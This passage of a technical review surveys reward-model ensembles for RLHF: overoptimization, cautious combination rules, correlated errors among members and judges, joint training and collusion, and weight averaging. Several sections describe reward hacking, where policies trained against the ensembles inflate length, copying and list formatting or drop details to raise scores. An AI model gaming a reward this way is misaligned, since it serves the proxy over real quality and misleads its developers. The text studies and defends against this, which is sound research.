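| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar response. The penalty seems effective, but these results also suggest that the reward model was very poor, since its highest-scoring response out of 512 on BigBench-Hard was almost always wrong. Penalizing uncertain scores can't fix a reward model that tends to score worse responses higher, so a developer with such a model should replace it.

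Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They attribute its unfamiliarity mainly to not following the required answer format, which is a useful signal on these tests but is little help in detecting subtler mistakes. The choice of features also matters. When they trained the second network to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features.

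This penalty can catch some errors that an ensemble's disagreement can't. If every member overrates a strange kind of response by the same amount, their scores agree, but the penalty can still lower the reward because the response is strange. The earlier result that scores alone can't reveal a shared error doesn't apply, because the second network has also learned which responses are typical. Neither method would catch a shared preference for something common, such as longer answers. The penalty also penalizes unusually good responses as well as unusually bad ones.

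### Cautious ensembles without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, every model tested with ordinary training had a win rate against its starting model that rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. Stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest gave a worse version than the best available.

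The paper's method, PEPO, applies the minimum rule to several policies, as described earlier. Each policy learns from a separate part of the comparisons, and a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any policy gives it. To sample exactly from this distribution, a developer draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest adjusted probability divided by the probability that policy gives it. This takes many attempts when the policies disagree, so the main experiments apply the rule to one word fragment at a time, which is faster but slightly less effective.

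PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the starting model on 76.1% of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. The better of two cautious methods that train a single policy reached 70.7% and 82.8%. The theory behind those two methods requires knowing which model wrote the responses in the training data, but several models, including GPT-4, wrote them here. Comparisons with single policies don't separate the effect of caution from that of combining several policies, so they are weaker evidence for the minimum rule than for cautious ensembles in general.

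PEPO needed only two members for the models with 7 billion parameters and three for Llama. Adding more made two of the three models worse, because each member then learned from less data. The paper's theoretical error bound grows with the square of the number of members, so the best ensemble is the smallest one that is reliably cautious. Larger ensembles didn't have this drawback in Coste and colleagues' experiments because they gave every member all the data.

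### Why caution helps in some experiments and not others

A simple model explains much of the conflict. Suppose the members' errors are normal, independent of quality, and equally variable for every response. Each member's score is then the true quality plus a shared error and an individual error. The scores' deviations from their mean depend only on the individual errors. By symmetry, these deviations are uncorrelated with the mean, and because the errors are normal, they are also independent of it. So once we know the mean score, disagreement gives no further information about quality, and any rule that reacts to it only adds noise to the choice.

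Taking the minimum score instead of the mean adds little noise. Suppose quality has variance 1 and five ensemble members have errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The mean score then has a variance of 1.6, and the minimum score has a variance of 1.72. The best of 32 responses by mean score is on average 2.07/√1.6 = 1.64 points better than a random response, compared with about 2.07/√1.72 = 1.58 by minimum score and 2.07/√2 = 1.46 with a single member. In this model, using the minimum loses a third of the improvement that averaging gives over a single member. A test with 120 problems could hardly detect a difference that small, so Afrin and Shihab's result is roughly what the theory predicts if errors are equally variable.

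The conclusion changes when errors vary more on some responses than on others. Suppose an ensemble has five members with no shared error, and each member's individual error has variance v on a particular response. If quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a response with mean score r̄ has an expected quality of r̄/(1 + v/5). A response with a mean score of 3 therefore has an expected quality of 2.5 if v = 1, but only 1 if v = 10. A response with a mean score of 2 and v = 1 has an expected quality of 1.67, so it is a better choice than one with a mean score of 3 and v = 10. A cautious rule can select the better response, while the mean rule selects the one with the higher score.

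Experiments provide some evidence that this happens. When Coste and colleagues optimized the mean, the policy moved to responses with more than twice the original disagreement, so the variance must differ between responses. Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the range of scores their judges could give, which made the uncertainty more similar across responses. With the widest range, the ordinary penalty produced 4.5 times as much variance between runs as the scaled penalty, but with the narrowest it produced only 1.8 times as much.

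The strength of optimization matters for the same reason. If the ensemble members score one response in 1,000 erratically, a sample of 32 contains such a response about 3% of the time, while a sample of 12,500 almost always contains several. Best-of-32 can therefore look safe under every combination rule. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more common once the policy has found them, which is consistent with cautious rules helping more there.

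Label noise considerably increased the initial disagreement between ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Averaging removes more error when the variance between seeds, σ², is larger, which is consistent with the larger gains they found under noise. The earlier formula also predicts diminishing returns from extra members, since a fourth member removes a further 8% of σ² and a fifth removes 5%. But all five members learned from the same reversed labels, so averaging left some of the error those labels caused.

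None of this explains why the minimum rule did so badly in the comparison by Fu and Xue. They used noisy human labels and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.01, which had suited the cautious rules before. Their reward models had far fewer comparisons to learn from, and a different judge decided the outcome. On a separate benchmark of helpfulness, their single reward model chose the better response only 44.6% of the time, and the three ensembles did so about 55% of the time. When members are this close to guessing, the lowest score may mostly come from whichever member is most wrong.

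The experiments also differ in the standard used to judge responses. Coste and colleagues used their gold model to label the small models' training data, so apart from deliberate noise, the small models were trained on exactly the quality they would be judged on. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same human labels as the small models, so it could share mistakes in those labels. Checking answers with a program avoids this problem, but only works for tasks with checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab tested how much the choice of standard matters by scoring the same responses with two strong reward models from different families. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.42 on mathematics. It was −0.21 on open-ended questions, where developers most need reward models, so a way of combining rewards that did well by one standard could easily do badly by the other.

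## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes, and can training make them differ?

An ensemble can correct or reveal a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same comparisons, and either could lead them to make the same mistakes. Researchers have varied the members' starting points to see how much that matters. They have also tried adding terms to the training loss to make the members differ.

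### How well disagreement tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, random final layer. They then trained each member's whole network on a different random half of the comparisons.

To measure the members' errors, the researchers treated a reward model trained on all the human feedback as the truth and trained ensembles on labels drawn from it. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving each member different data had no significant effect.

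Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose training comparisons. From each random batch of 16, they picked the comparison the ensemble members disagreed about most, up to a total of 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on random comparisons. The same idea had worked for Krogh and Vedelsby's small networks, but those didn't start from a shared pretrained model.

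Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members make the same mistakes because they all start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes that model only a little, so it needs few comparisons but also leaves the members similar to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models separately, which is much more expensive.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

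Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suggestion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

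On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally good. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two of them gave the same summary out of 64 the highest score only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model, and 26% if they didn't.

The table shows how much best-of-64 raised the average score on Reddit summaries, measured by the reward model that picked the summaries and by the other reward models.

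| Size of reward models | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At the largest size, 76% of the gain remained when measured with models that had a different pretraining seed, and 89% remained with models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as changing the pretraining seed did. At the smallest size, it revealed about a quarter as much.

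As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

### Which ensembles did better

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their pretraining seeds or their fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, scored the responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best-of-n response scored higher than one from the original policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for helpfulness.

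| Reward | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Helpfulness, 220 million | Helpfulness, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining seeds, median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
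| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped in every comparison. With the largest models, the minimum rule was the worst of the four rules on both tasks, though it still beat a single model. The cautious rules slightly beat the mean only for summaries judged by small models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting, which fits Coste and colleagues' earlier finding that cautious rules helped most when labels were noisy.

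The choice of seeds mattered more in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the average score from the larger model for helpfulness policies trained on the smallest reward models, as the KL penalty τ weakens.

| Reward | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
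| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

With the weakest penalty, every policy overoptimized, but policies trained against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds lost far less than the others. When the members' scores were averaged, varying the pretraining seed instead of the fine-tuning seed raised the policy's score by 1.18 points. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average raised the score by 0.20 points for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and lowered it by 0.58 for the pretraining-seed ensemble. In this experiment, the choice of ensemble members therefore mattered much more than how cautiously their scores were combined.

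The judging model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the first judge's had. In best-of-n, it rated ensembles with different pretraining above those with different fine-tuning, but the difference was significant only for summaries, not for helpfulness.

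### Errors that every member shared

Five kinds of reward hacking persisted even when ensemble members had different pretraining. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons were formatted as lists, but the trained policy used lists about half the time. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly, and different pretraining was no better than different fine-tuning.

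Annotators slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and more copying, which explains the direction of those two errors but not their size. The data doesn't explain the lists as easily, because preferred and rejected responses contained them equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues think the problem is extrapolation. Ensemble members may disagree about close cases like those in their training data, but agree about extreme responses unlike any in that data.

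Cautious ways of combining scores can still reward a mistake that all members share, even when their disagreement grows with it. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters, although extra length has no value. A response that is 1,000 characters too long gets 9, 10 and 11 undeserved points. The minimum rule still adds 9 points, the mean minus the standard deviation adds 9.2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 adds 9.7. The variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so it stops the score from rising with length, but only beyond 15,000 extra characters.

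Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for how far a response is from the training data. The familiarity penalty that Yu, Wu and Block tested is one such method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that some methods of this kind use a single network and detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as ensembles do.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

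Models from different developers differ in more than their random seed, so their errors might be less alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges on four datasets. Three datasets involved reasoning about short texts, such as whether one statement follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The fourth was RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Kohli calculated the effective number of judges with the same formula Afrin and Shihab use for reward models.

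| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Nine judges were about as useful as two independent ones. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

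Some of this overlap could arise because some questions are hard for all the judges. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the overlap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

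Mixing judges from different families helped surprisingly little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and different-family correlations was larger, at about 0.11.

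Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger group of 71 models, tested on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added only about 2 points. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

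Kim and colleagues also found that grading models against another model's answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. A reward model could overrate a policy's mistakes in the same way if both come from similar language models.

These studies count right and wrong answers, which could be more or less correlated than reward model scores are. The few measurements of scores are no more encouraging. In the earlier experiment by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

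### Training the members together

If seeds and families don't provide enough variety, the training loss might. Developers normally train each member on its own loss. The obvious alternative is to train all members together on the loss of their combined prediction, since that is what the ensemble will use. Jeffares and colleagues connect the two approaches with a parameter β:

training loss = members' average loss − β · ambiguity.

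At β = 0, each member trains independently. At β = 1, the formula equals the ensemble's own loss, by the ambiguity identity. Values in between reward disagreement, but less than β = 1 does.

For squared error, the formula changes what each member learns from a mistake. Training moves member i's score in proportion to

(1 − β)(r_i − q) + β(r̄ − q),

and in the direction that reduces this quantity. With β = 0, the member corrects its own error. With β = 1, it corrects the ensemble's error instead. Suppose three members score a response 0, 2 and 4 and its true quality is 1. The ensemble's mean is 1 point too high, so joint training lowers all three scores, including the 0 that was already too low.

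An older method, negative correlation learning, does nearly the same thing. It adds a penalty to each member's loss, equal to the member's deviation from the ensemble's mean multiplied by the sum of the other members' deviations. With scores of 0, 2 and 4, the first member's penalty is −2 × 2 = −4. All deviations add up to zero, so the other members' deviations always sum to the negative of the member's own. The penalty is therefore minus the member's squared deviation, and its average over the members is minus the ambiguity. Jeffares and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that the two approaches are equivalent for squared error, apart from a scaling factor.

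Joint training has a weakness that the formula makes easy to see. As an earlier example showed, offsetting changes to two members' scores can raise the members' average loss and the ambiguity by the same amount, x, without changing the ensemble's mean. The training loss then changes by

(1 − β) · x.

When β is below 1, these offsetting errors raise the training loss. At β = 1 they leave it unchanged, and above 1 they lower it without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same breakdown occurs above β = 1 for a very wide class of losses.

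This is the learner collusion that made jointly trained ensembles less accurate on ImageNet. Jeffares and colleagues tested for it directly by training networks on several tabular regression datasets. As β approached 1, disagreement rose sharply, often well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, which left the ensemble's average bias unchanged, typically removed about half of the disagreement. Randomly removing some members also hurt these ensembles much more than it hurt independently trained ones, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled.

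Reward models could increase their measured diversity without changing their preferences even more easily, because their scores have no fixed zero. If the training loss rewarded the variance of raw scores, one member could add 100 to every score and another could subtract 100, which would greatly increase the variance without changing how either member ranks responses.

Measuring disagreement between leads avoids that problem but doesn't prevent collusion in general. Suppose three members all give the better response a lead of +1. If the leads change to +11, +1 and −9, the mean stays at +1 and the ensemble's log loss stays at 0.31. The disagreement in the log-loss identity rises from 0 to 2.79, even though the third member now scores the worse response far above the better one. A developer who applied the minimum rule to these members would be relying on individual scores that are meaningful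 only when averaged.

### Rewarding disagreement in the loss

Smaller values of β avoid the worst of this but may still do harm. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four terms that encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and did not significantly change another 29%.

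One of the four terms is the ambiguity formula above. With three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% at β = 0 to 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9. Slightly discouraging disagreement gave 71.4%, almost the same as ordinary training.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that large networks already classify most images correctly and with high confidence. If every member gives the right answer a probability near 1, members can disagree only if at least one gives it a lower probability. A training term that rewards disagreement can't target only the test predictions that will be wrong, so it also creates disagreement on correct ones. In their tests, the images with the most disagreement were mostly ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

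This may not apply to reward models. The models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained were right on only about 65% to 71% of comparisons in the two preference tasks, so they had fewer correct and confident predictions to spoil. Their scores are also unbounded, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks predicting unbounded numbers can benefit from loss terms that encourage disagreement. But Jeffares and colleagues measured collusion in that same setting, so unbounded scores also create a risk of collusion.

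Abe and colleagues also tried combining different network designs, which makes the members disagree more without making them less accurate. This helped slightly when the members were equally good, but using better members helped much more, even though better networks disagreed less.

For a reward model ensemble, following that advice can make errors harder to detect. Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their mean error is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44. Five more accurate members with an error variance of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6 give 0.36 + 0.24/5 = 0.41. The second ensemble is more accurate, but 88% of its remaining error variance is shared, compared with 68% for the first. Comparing its members' scores therefore reveals less about the errors that optimization can exploit.

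Some reward model researchers have added a diversity term anyway. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, so its ensemble members share a language model and differ only in small added matrices. Random starting weights alone did not produce satisfactory uncertainty estimates, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity. It therefore adds to the usual ranking loss a term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

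The nuclear norm is a substitute for the rank of a matrix, which is hard to optimize directly. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has a nuclear norm of 1.41, while one with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a nuclear norm of 2, although both contain two ones and two zeros. A second term keeps training from raising the norm just by making the weights larger. After training, the standard deviation of the members' scores measures uncertainty.

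This method encourages differences between weights rather than between predictions, so it doesn't directly reward offsetting scores. Abe and colleagues left such methods out of their study, so their negative results may not carry over. But networks with different weights can still give the same scores, including the same undeserved points for length. A useful test would check whether disagreement rises specifically on responses that the ensemble overrates.

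*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration of common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Model size and initialization had the largest effect on performance, and the paper concludes that most earlier studies could have benefited from different design choices. The finding about initialization agrees with the experiments on pretraining seeds, where changing the members' starting point had a larger effect than changing the combination rule.

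### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to reward hacking by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into one network. This network needs no more compute to run than a single reward model.

If the members' weights are close together, the merged network's score is close to the members' mean score. Each member's weights are the average weights plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. The effect of a small deviation on the score is approximately linear, so these effects cancel in the mean. The remaining difference between the two scores depends on the squares of the deviations, so it is small when the deviations are small.

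If the weights are far apart, merging can fail completely. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. A member with weights of 1 and 1 gives the same output as a member with weights of −1 and −1, so averaging their outputs changes nothing. But averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input. *WARM* relies on an earlier observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoid this problem, because the weights on a straight line between theirs also give good models.

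Weight averaging thus requires shared pretraining, which made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles less varied. It also produces only one score per response, so a developer must keep the original members to apply the minimum rule or a variance penalty, or to use disagreement as a warning.

These drawbacks may matter less than the saving in computation. The merged model that Fu and Xue built from jointly trained experts did at least as well as most of the ensembles they compared it with, though its gold score also eventually fell. Averaging weights probably won't remove errors that every member learned from the same comparisons. The journalist Montti quotes Ramé and colleagues as acknowledging that their method doesn't fully remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".
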